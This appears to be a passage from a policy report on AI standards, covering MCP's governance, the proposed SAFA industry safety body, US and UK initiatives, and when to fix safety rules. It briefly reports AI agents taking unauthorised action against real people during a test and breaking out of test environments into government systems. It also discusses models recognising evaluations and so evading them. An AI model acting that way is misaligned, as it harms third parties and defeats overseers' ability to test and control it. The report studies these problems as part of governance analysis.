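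Anyone can propose a change to the project, more than 2,500 people have contributed, and it reserves no places for particular companies. But according to Bucknall and colleagues, all of its lead and core maintainers work for the AAIF's eight top-tier members, which are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The foundation's charter caps this top tier, called platinum, at eight members. Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and considers new projects, and one to the technical committee. Gold members, of which there were 18 at launch, share one board seat and have none on the technical committee. Silver and associate members have no seats on either. For the first three years, any platinum member that contributed a project can veto changes to the charter, new rules, additional projects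 and any increase in the cap. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI each have this veto.

Bucknall and colleagues contrast this with the internet's standards body, the IETF. Each year, ten volunteers drawn at random from its regular participants form a nominating committee that chooses many of its leaders.

| | How people become leaders | How participants can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | A randomly selected committee appoints them, usually for two years | Twenty eligible participants can petition for a recall committee, which can remove a leader by a three-quarters vote |
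| MCP lead maintainers | The remaining lead maintainer appoints them for life | No procedure |
| AAIF governing board | Platinum members appoint one each, and gold members share one | No procedure |

Other Linux Foundation projects also give participants more power. Active contributors to Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, elect its seven-member steering committee. PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, has a lead maintainer much like MCP's, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

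Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could use this power to favour their employers' products, block features that help competitors or refuse to add a security measure that their employers dislike, though they do not accuse anyone of doing so. Their claim that only two people could decide to make MCP more accountable is slightly too strong. Under the rules on the Model Context Protocol's website, only the two lead maintainers can propose a change to the governance structure, but two-thirds of the core maintainers must approve it, and so must LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company to which MCP legally belongs. This is a limited check on the lead maintainers, since they can also remove core maintainers.

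### Arguments in favour of the arrangement

Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated control may be good for security. Unlike the ARPANET's managers, MCP's leaders cannot cut off anyone who refuses a change, but they changed the preferred registration method within eight months of introducing the flawed one. However, concentrated control speeds up a fix only when the people in control agree that something needs fixing, as the dispute over commands shows.

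A related defence is that a fast-growing project needs a few people with a consistent plan and can share power later. Bucknall and colleagues reply that only the three-year veto has an end date, while the lead maintainers' appointments and the cap on platinum members have none.

The IETF has flaws too. Contributors from a handful of companies have proposed many of its key protocols, and critics say its confrontational style discourages non-profit organisations. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They use the IETF to show that a technical body can hold its leaders accountable to participants, but do not suggest that MCP should copy it.

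Finally, MCP's licence allows anyone to copy the code and start a rival project, which developers call forking. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that this would work in practice. A fork would have to compete with a protocol that already has thousands of servers, and most of the companies that might finance one already support MCP through the AAIF. Arthur modelled this kind of lock-in. Forking also does not help people who depend on MCP but do not write code for it.

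Switching to a new standard might be easier for MCP than for railways or phones, because AI can do much of the work. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62 percent of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6 percent in January 2025. If AI can rewrite thousands of servers for a new protocol, or write a gateway between the two, the installed base will be less of an obstacle. A fork would still need the major AI companies to support it in their applications, and those companies control the AAIF.

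### The US initiative

The US government has chosen to support industry's protocols rather than write its own. Under its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, launched on 17 February 2026, NIST will publish voluntary guidelines to inform industry's standards and work to maintain American leadership in international standards bodies. Its stated aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". NIST will also look for obstacles to open agent protocols, while the National Science Foundation invests in the protocols' security. In addition, NIST will research how people and computer systems can verify an agent's identity. It invited comments on agent security until 9 March and on agent identity until 2 April.

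The initiative imposes no requirements, so it has less force than the National Science Foundation had in the 1980s, when it required anyone joining its network to use TCP/IP. Bucknall and colleagues see the initiative as a sign that governments are beginning to accept de facto standards from industry, and they expect slower, traditional standards work to lose out if it ignores those standards. The International Telecommunication Union and a Chinese government research academy have also begun work on standards for agents.

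### Changes since October 2026

MCP has continued to change since Bucknall and colleagues published their comparison. In October its maintainers released a test version of a feature for sharing "skills", which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. A test version of "events" followed in November, which lets a server notify an application when something happens so the application doesn't have to keep checking. *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP* (Delimarsky and St. Charles, 2026) describes early work on letting agents send files directly to storage instead of through the MCP server.

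The maintainers also plan to improve how servers identify agents. In August, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) explained in *The New MCP Roadmap* that MCP's current authorisation relies on a person approving access in a browser, which doesn't suit an agent that works while its user is away or that gives part of a job to another agent. They want servers to recognise such agents through existing identity standards, and they want each access credential to work only for the application that received it, so that a thief can't use it.

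On 11 November the maintainers announced that they would publish a new version of the specification every six months, generally at the end of March and September. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets the next release for 30 March 2027. A proposal that misses its deadline will wait for the following version instead of delaying the release. New features must be final two and a half months before publication. In the last month, the core maintainers will accept only critical security fixes and fixes for serious defects, and must vote on each one.

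As with the mobile phone industry's schedule, contributors know when they can next argue for a change, but the wait is much shorter. On the regular timetable, anyone who wants a new security feature in the March version has until about mid-January 2027 to get it approved.

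## Plans for a frontier AI standards body, 2026

By mid-2026 rival AI companies shared a foundation that maintained their agent protocols, but each still wrote its own safety framework. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called in an essay for an American-led body to set safety standards for the most advanced models. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

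### From an essay to a plan

Hassabis wanted the body to develop standard tests (benchmarks) of what models can do in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity and biology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development (Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026)). Hassabis expected industry to pay most of the body's costs, because it would have to hire leading researchers and buy a lot of computing power.

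Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of the technology companies Block and Box endorsed the idea within a week, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with a stronger one from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block model releases from its first day.

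Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) attributes the failure to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both explanations may be right, since Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

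The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies' talks began before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a body based on Hassabis's proposal. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

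The details of SAFA come from people who spoke to The Information anonymously, so they may be incomplete or out of date. As of 5 December 2026, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch.

### What the authority would do

李 lists four jobs that the working group had planned for SAFA:

1. support outside testing of models before release
2. write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
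3. spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice
4. set qualifications for independent auditors and the firms that employ them.

The third job could fill a large gap, because the companies that signed the Seoul commitments each set their own risk thresholds. A shared definition would let outsiders compare them. The fourth could give SAFA influence over companies that never join. Illinois law will require audits, and SAFA's private list of qualified auditors would gain legal weight if state officials accepted it for them.

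The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to supplement its tests. Testing also carries risks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test. A new body that tested models would therefore need secure facilities.

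Membership was also undecided. SAFA would set benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier models and need evaluation. Unlike a compute threshold, a benchmark can be applied only once there is a model to test. 李 reports that the group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, though their models could come under the standards later if they reached the benchmark threshold.

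Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, both possible scientific advisers, already had ties to organisations SAFA would deal with. Barnes founded METR, which reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

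### How FINRA works, and what the plan leaves out

Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit, funded by members' fees, that writes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes. Its authority comes from a 1938 amendment to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which let associations of brokers register with the SEC and regulate their members. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered in 1939 and became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

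Membership was voluntary at first. But the 1938 law let the association bar its members from giving non-member firms better prices than they gave the public, so firms that stayed out lost the trade discount, and most that needed it joined. In 1983, Congress made membership mandatory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public.

The SEC reviews FINRA's rules, usually after asking for public comment, and can change them itself. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when the 1938 law passed, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. FINRA examines firms and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. Its largest penalty came in 2021, when it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million to customers. Firms can appeal penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court.

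| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Securities Exchange Act | None |
| Government supervisor | SEC | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Undecided |
| Force of its rules | Binding on members | Voluntary |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None announced |

SAFA's standards are voluntary, according to *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. A company that disliked one could apparently ignore it or leave.

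The lack of a government supervisor also limits how much power SAFA could acquire later. American courts allow a private body to help enforce federal law only if a government agency has the final say. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Congress therefore could not make SAFA's standards compulsory and leave SAFA to enforce them alone.

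FINRA is also much less dependent on any one member. It has more than 3,000 member firms. Its by-laws require more governors from outside the industry than from within it, and small firms elect three governors. If SAFA began with three members paying similar fees, expelling one would cost it about a third of its income.

Legal powers and a supervisor make enforcement possible, but examiners still have to find the wrongdoing, and FINRA has missed serious cases. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor. Neither that body nor the SEC, which had received detailed warnings, exposed him before he confessed in 2008.

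The early history of FINRA's predecessor offers SAFA some encouragement, because the association gained nearly all its members by making membership profitable, long before the law required anyone to join. SAFA doesn't yet have an incentive like the trade discount. It might get one if insurers, large customers or state officials started asking for its approval, as American builders and shops came to ask for Underwriters Laboratories' mark.

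### The American government's own arrangements

On 2 June 2026, six weeks before Hassabis's essay, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that licensing resulted. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the same kind of law that once limited encryption keys to 40 bits, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

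Officials presented the framework for evaluating AI models to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August. The administration planned to share the details only with selected companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller laboratories objected (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). On 9 September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asked Trump to publish the framework in a letter on ARI's website (2026).

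There is a reasonable case for keeping the framework's exact test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass them, and they might help an attacker. These reasons do not apply to the procedure, the risks covered or the standard that a model must meet. The history of encryption also favours openness, since NIST chose AES in public and secrecy hid the weakness in GEA-1 for years.

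In late September Trump announced a separate voluntary safety pact after meeting executives including Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Elon Musk and Google's Sundar Pichai (TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). He also created a task force (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its chair, Jay Clayton, oversaw FINRA when he chaired the SEC.

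The pact is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the task force set its deadlines in early December. Companies are to establish internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

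These deadlines may come before SAFA sets any qualifications for evaluators. If they do, companies will choose evaluators by their own criteria, and SAFA may later find it easier to approve the firms already doing the work than to exclude them.

### Britain's plans

On 22 September 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, committed the country to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and openly. The same day, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. The AI Security Institute set out its part on 12 October. It plans to establish good practice before formal standards, starting with the techniques that developers most urgently need and working with companies and other governments. It does not want to impose requirements.

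The institute names the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence as its American partner. This appears to be CAISI under a new name, adopted after Trump announced that the government would call AI "Super Intelligence". The institute and CAISI had already worked together in July, when they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

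The British institute can develop best practice only with companies that cooperate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say its testing found dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but warn that its early access to models is under threat because no law requires companies to grant it. The institute's director said in 2025 that companies take part because they want to learn about dangers in their own software (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). That motive could weaken if a company came to trust its own tests more, or if a government test delayed a profitable release.

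*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the missing legal powers, which include statutory access to models, independent checks of companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reports and the ability to stop dangerous work. Independent checks and incident reports are also on SAFA's list. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so for now the institute will keep relying on goodwill.

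Two sets of principles followed within days of each other. On 30 November, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), lists its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. One clear advantage over SAFA is that China belongs to the G20. But the proposal needs the agreement of governments that want very different things from AI, and Britain holds the presidency for only a year.

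Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI are among those that have already signed the Dumfries House Principles. King Charles III invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts conferences, drafted the ten principles over the next two months. The signatories promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that remain under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They contain no tests that a company could fail, and their main use may be to give critics something to quote to the signatories.

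### The case for company-led standards

Companies know the most about their models. ARI opposes leaving safety standards to developers but accepts that the leading laboratories have deep technical expertise. Engineers who train a model know which tests it might pass by luck and which safeguards slow it down. Much of this knowledge is not public, and formal committees would have to acquire it before writing standards.

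Companies can also move faster. Hassabis hoped to go from an essay to a working body in about six months, while the first European harmonised standard for AI took more than three years from request to publication. When a new model makes a test obsolete, a private body can revise it without waiting for national votes.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British institute has recruited top technical staff on lower salaries than companies pay. This weakens one of Hassabis's arguments for industry money, that it would help attract the best researchers. Computing power is a better argument, since tests of the most capable agents are expensive to run.

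### The case against

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories on 13 September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs rules. "The dispute is over who writes them, who gets to participate," he wrote (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Cohere competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so Gomez has his own interest in the dispute, as they do.

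Testing, incident reporting and audits cost roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one, so they are a bigger burden for the small one. The plan partly addresses this by leaving most other developers out of the first round. But a company outside the first round has little say in the standards it may have to meet later. Qualcomm was in a similar position at ETSI in the 1990s.

Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised self-regulation in September, according to Stan. 李 reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concerns about risk by founding another organisation. The Forum is a fair test of this complaint because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped to found it with similar aims, now want a second body.

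ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a regulator set the standards with advice from industry. The regulator would consider industry practice alongside the government's technical analysis and independent research, and could not lower a standard once it was set. The ban on lowering standards would have stopped changes like Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause. It would also preserve any requirement that turned out to be useless, at least until the nine-year mark, when the scheme would expire unless Congress renewed it.

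RAND considers several models for AI security workable, including an industry consortium that certifies compliant firms, government-enforced standards, and a federal programme that authorises developers to supply the government. SAFA resembles the consortium. The federal programme would give developers a commercial reason to comply, which SAFA's members have not yet found.

A more practical objection is that dangerous abilities will spread beyond SAFA's members. The British institute found in 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. If that gap holds, a safeguard that only SAFA's members adopt gives defenders a few useful months to prepare but does not stop the abilities from spreading.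 An American-led body would also find it hard to recruit Chinese developers, who must follow their own government's rules.

Antitrust law may constrain the three companies more than their critics do. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, learned that the National Fire Protection Association might allow plastic conduit in its widely used electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that writing a private standard did not make the manufacturers immune from an antitrust suit. A 2004 law limits the damages a standards organisation can face if it notifies the authorities and follows open, balanced procedures. A body run by three competitors might not qualify, and the law does not protect participating companies.

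Federal oversight would have reduced the antitrust risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC had the power to supervise them. Without a supervisor, Hassabis's idea of a coordinated slowdown would be especially exposed to an antitrust challenge, since an agreement among competitors to delay their products can look like an agreement to restrict supply. The companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

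## Is it too early or too late to set AI safety standards?

OpenAI, one of the three companies planning a private standards body, also wants Congress to pass binding safety rules soon. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (9 September 2026) that waiting too long had become riskier than starting with imperfect rules.

### The case for acting now

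Lehane compares lawmakers to the people who defend computer systems. Defenders can use frontier models to find and repair flaws, but only until attackers have equally good models. Lawmakers likewise have what Lehane calls "a closing window to establish durable safeguards" before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it.

The first rules would come from the states. OpenAI has supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Lehane hopes other states will copy them until they form a de facto national baseline, which Congress could then make federal law. Lehane has endorsed four more California bills, two of them on who may assess or audit AI systems. OpenAI had not previously backed some of these bills, but reconsidered after the recent jump in AI capabilities.

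In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in November, starting from a concern with economic growth. The committee argued that people will not adopt AI they distrust, and that recent incidents had damaged trust, including some in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. It listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI, including missing definitions of acceptable harm and weak protection for whistleblowers. Companies can also refuse to act when the AI Security Institute disagrees with them about a risk.

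The premise that AI is moving faster than its overseers has good support. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter from the institute, according to the transcript that the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that on the current course AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to control them.

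But a fast-moving technology makes a rule urgent without making it permanent. Lehane's window is the time in which rules could still prevent harm, and the economists' window is the time in which a standard is still easy to change. The two need not end together. A law on dangerous hacking abilities, for example, might come too late to stop them from spreading and still be easy to amend.

Lehane's confidence that governments can strengthen weak rules later has less support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, relies on the same idea. Since the start of 2025, some AI rules have become stronger and others weaker. Illinois required audits after California and New York had dropped them, but President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and both OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their frameworks. A federal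 law would also be harder to revise than a state law, because Congress would have to act again. If it overrode state laws, no state could add a missing requirement, as Illinois did with audits.

The committee's warning about voluntary cooperation is better founded, and it depends less on the state of the science. Officials who can demand access to a model or a report on an accident do not need to know yet which test is best. GSM's designers took a similar precaution when they made every phone capable of frequency hopping, which operators could turn on years later. Defining acceptable harm depends more on the science, because a definition is of little use without a test, as Europe found with nanomaterials.

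Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government has chosen to seek international agreement before it introduces an AI law. It has reason to, since American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction make most of the leading models. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan needs both the United States and China. Burnham himself told MPs that the decisive decisions would be made in this period, so it is hard to justify delaying a power of access until rivals reach a deal.

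### The case for leaving the frontier to others

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a June 2025 paper by the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi, argues that formal bodies such as ISO should concentrate on "trailing-edge" matters, where good practice is well established, and not try to standardise the newest AI. Faster organisations, such as the AI security institutes and industry consortia, would handle "leading-edge" work such as new ways of testing models. For example, a formal standard might require a company to test its models for a certain risk, while an institute would specify the test and change it as needed.

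Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, including people who write formal standards, people in rival organisations, and users of standards in government and business. Their case study was fairness in large language models.

- Even ISO's faster procedures are slow by AI's timetable, and their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture them.
- One interviewee thought a newcomer needed more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.
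- Efforts to include more people slowed the work further, because new members reopened questions on which the group had nearly agreed.
- Models change so often that a certificate might lose its value soon after an auditor issues it.

Engineers developed most fairness methods for systems that sort people into groups, for instance by choosing which job applicants to interview. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is below 80 percent of the most favoured group's rate. If a system picks 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 70 percent, which is below the threshold. A language model that writes job references selects nobody, so it has no selection rates to compare. One interviewee said that a system following the rule would be illegal in Britain.

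The interviews are good evidence of how formal bodies work but weaker evidence about frontier safety. People disagree about what fairness is, but hardly anyone disputes that a model should not help to make a biological weapon, and Roberts and Ziosi do not present fairness as a representative case. Later events support them on speed, since the European standard EN 18286 took three years even though it covers management procedures, the kind of subject they recommend. They were less accurate about interoperability. They wrote that AI was "not like a rail gauge" because companies' systems had little need to work together, but within months MCP had become a de facto standard.

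Roberts and Ziosi considered letting new organisations replace the formal bodies, as the IETF did for the internet. They rejected the idea because AI safety standards, unlike the internet's, are what Cihon called enforced standards, which companies have little reason to write unless pressed. Their own proposal has the same weakness, since neither an institute nor a consortium can compel anyone. Somebody would also have to decide when a matter was settled enough for a formal body to take over. If developers keep replacing their models every few months, formal standards could stay several generations behind.

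Faveri and colleagues worry more about delay, arguing that nobody can retrofit standards and certification once companies' own practices are entrenched. That is too strong, since engineers added encryption to an established web, although it took about two decades.

Other researchers want to start drafting now and leave binding requirements until later. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes open discussion and successive drafts for a young field that studies what happens inside models and has no agreed rules. It argues that early drafts will reveal where researchers disagree, and that the field may become too varied to organise if it grows for years without them.

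*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) follows the example of the TOP Guidelines on openness in scientific publishing. A committee proposed those in 2015, thousands of journals and organisations adopted them, and a substantially revised version appeared in 2025. Institutions could likewise require single items of the AI guidelines, such as registering a trial in advance, once they agree on them. But ten years is a long time in AI. NIST is trying to go faster with "zero drafts", preliminary texts it prepares with public comments so that a formal committee does not have to start from nothing.

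### How an early safety standard can do harm

If a government writes a test into law, every company has a reason to pass it, whether or not it measures the danger. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), good standardised tests are hard to design because benchmarks miss much of the real world's complexity. Tests of a model's values can give very different results depending on simple details of the experiment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

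An invented example shows how a test can lose its value while the law stays the same. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous and harmless models always pass the test. It catches 80 percent of the dangerous models that do not recognise it as a test, but only 20 percent of those that do.

| Share of dangerous models that recognise the test | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models among those that pass |
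|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 74 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 70 percent | 38 percent | 6.4 percent |

A model with a certificate would now be more than twice as likely to be dangerous, though the pass mark had not moved.

Legal recognition also makes a poor test harder to replace. A company that has passed can show that it obeyed the law, and its auditors have trained their staff to run that test, so switching to a better one would bring both new costs. Similarly, web servers still accepted ciphers that met the 40-bit export limit 15 years after the government relaxed it.

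Lawmakers have already adopted one measure that aged badly, the compute threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the computation spent on a model's initial training as its example of a proxy that went wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that more of the improvement in AI models now comes from techniques applied after initial training. One of these lets a model use more computing power while it answers, which a total of training operations leaves out.

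*Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the leaders on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition keeps up with the technology, but it would cover very few systems if progress slowed and very many if it sped up.

Insurers might help retire useless tests, because an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes loses money if it relies on one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers should help write AI standards because they have to balance thoroughness against cost. Their involvement should work best for frequent, moderate losses, since they have little data on rare disasters.

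### What AI changes about the cost of switching

Companies replace their AI models within months, so a standard that depends on one model's features has little time to build an installed base. A typist's training could last a whole career. AI can also do some of the work of switching to a new standard.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the clearest case. Jarred Sumner had written Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, in the programming language Zig. He wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He estimated that a small team would have needed a full year to rewrite the 535,496 lines of Zig. With Anthropic's model Claude, he did it in 11 days.

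1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig into Rust, and Claude wrote them up as a guide.
2. Claude translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
3. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked on the rest. Two other copies checked each piece of work, with instructions to look for errors.
4. Claude corrected the new version until it passed Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks.

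Simon Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, puts the cost at about $165,000, based on Anthropic's public prices. Anthropic's coding tool has used the new version since June, and Willison reports that barely anyone noticed. Sumner had an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but the tool's users did not.

Rewriting Bun took little effort partly because people and programs outside the project could use it exactly as before. One company owned Bun and could decide on the rewrite alone. The existing tests did not depend on the programming language, so they could show whether the new version behaved like the old one.

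Changing a standard also requires changes from the people who rely on it. AI could have rewritten much of the internet's software for IPv6, but a network that converted early would still have had to run IPv4 until the others converted. Companies whose contracts name a standard would have to renegotiate with each customer. Auditors would still have to visit and interview staff, and legislators would still have to vote. The EU took about eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026, to pass the amendment that postponed its rules for high-risk AI.

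AI has therefore reduced the engineering work of switching standards much more than the work of getting others to agree. This matters most for agent protocols, which consist largely of software. The other AI standards never required much software, so cheaper programming does little to make them easier to change.

### Five kinds of AI standard

The table applies David's three conditions, which he drew from the history of QWERTY, to the main kinds of AI standard. A recurring window is one that reopens at intervals.

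| Standard | Interrelated parts | Increasing returns from common use | Investment that is costly to reverse | Window | Can a few firms fix it by adopting it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent protocols | Strong | Strong | Moderate, and falling | Closing for the choice of protocol, recurring for its features | Yes |
| Compute thresholds | Weak | Weak | Low | Recurring | No |
| Duty to publish a safety framework | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Closing | No, but they can supply the model for a law |
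| Promises inside the framework | Weak | Weak | Low | Open | No |
| Capability tests | Weak, but growing | Moderate | Low | Recurring | Possibly, through a shared body |

Agent protocols most resemble QWERTY. The support of a few large AI companies was enough to establish MCP, and a rival would have little chance now, but MCP's maintainers reconsider its features every six months.

The duty to publish a framework meets David's conditions only moderately, yet it is harder to undo than anything else in the table except the choice of agent protocol, because it is written into law. Audits and incident reports now build on the frameworks, companies have hired staff to write them, and a framework written for one state can largely be reused in another. As Collingridge would have expected, groups have formed with an interest in keeping the arrangement.

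At the other extreme, a company's own promises are easy to change. Nobody else's product depends on what Anthropic says it will do at a given threshold, so Anthropic can change it without disrupting anyone's equipment. Adoption by several companies hasn't made these promises permanent either, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised theirs.

Capability tests become outdated with each generation of models, so the choice of which tests to use has to be made again. That choice could become fixed if state officials, auditors and insurers all began to rely on the same tests. The planned standards body could lead them to do so, even with only three members.

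### Keeping the choice open

Lawmakers who have to act before good tests exist can make their rules easier to change. AI laws already include at least four ways to do this.

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law. Utah's 2024 law on AI, which mainly requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI, was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027. But an expiry date lets opponents end a rule just by delaying its renewal. By contrast, the European Commission's power to amend parts of the EU's AI Act lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

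A scheduled review is safer because the rule stays in force while officials study it. California officials will review SB 53's definitions every year but can only recommend changes, so an outdated definition stays in the law until legislators amend it.

A threshold that regulators can amend avoids that wait. The Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold, for example, and add other indicators as training becomes more efficient. This is the best of the four devices for a number that everyone expects to become outdated. But it gives companies an ongoing reason to lobby the Commission, and they cannot be sure that a model outside the rules today will stay outside them.

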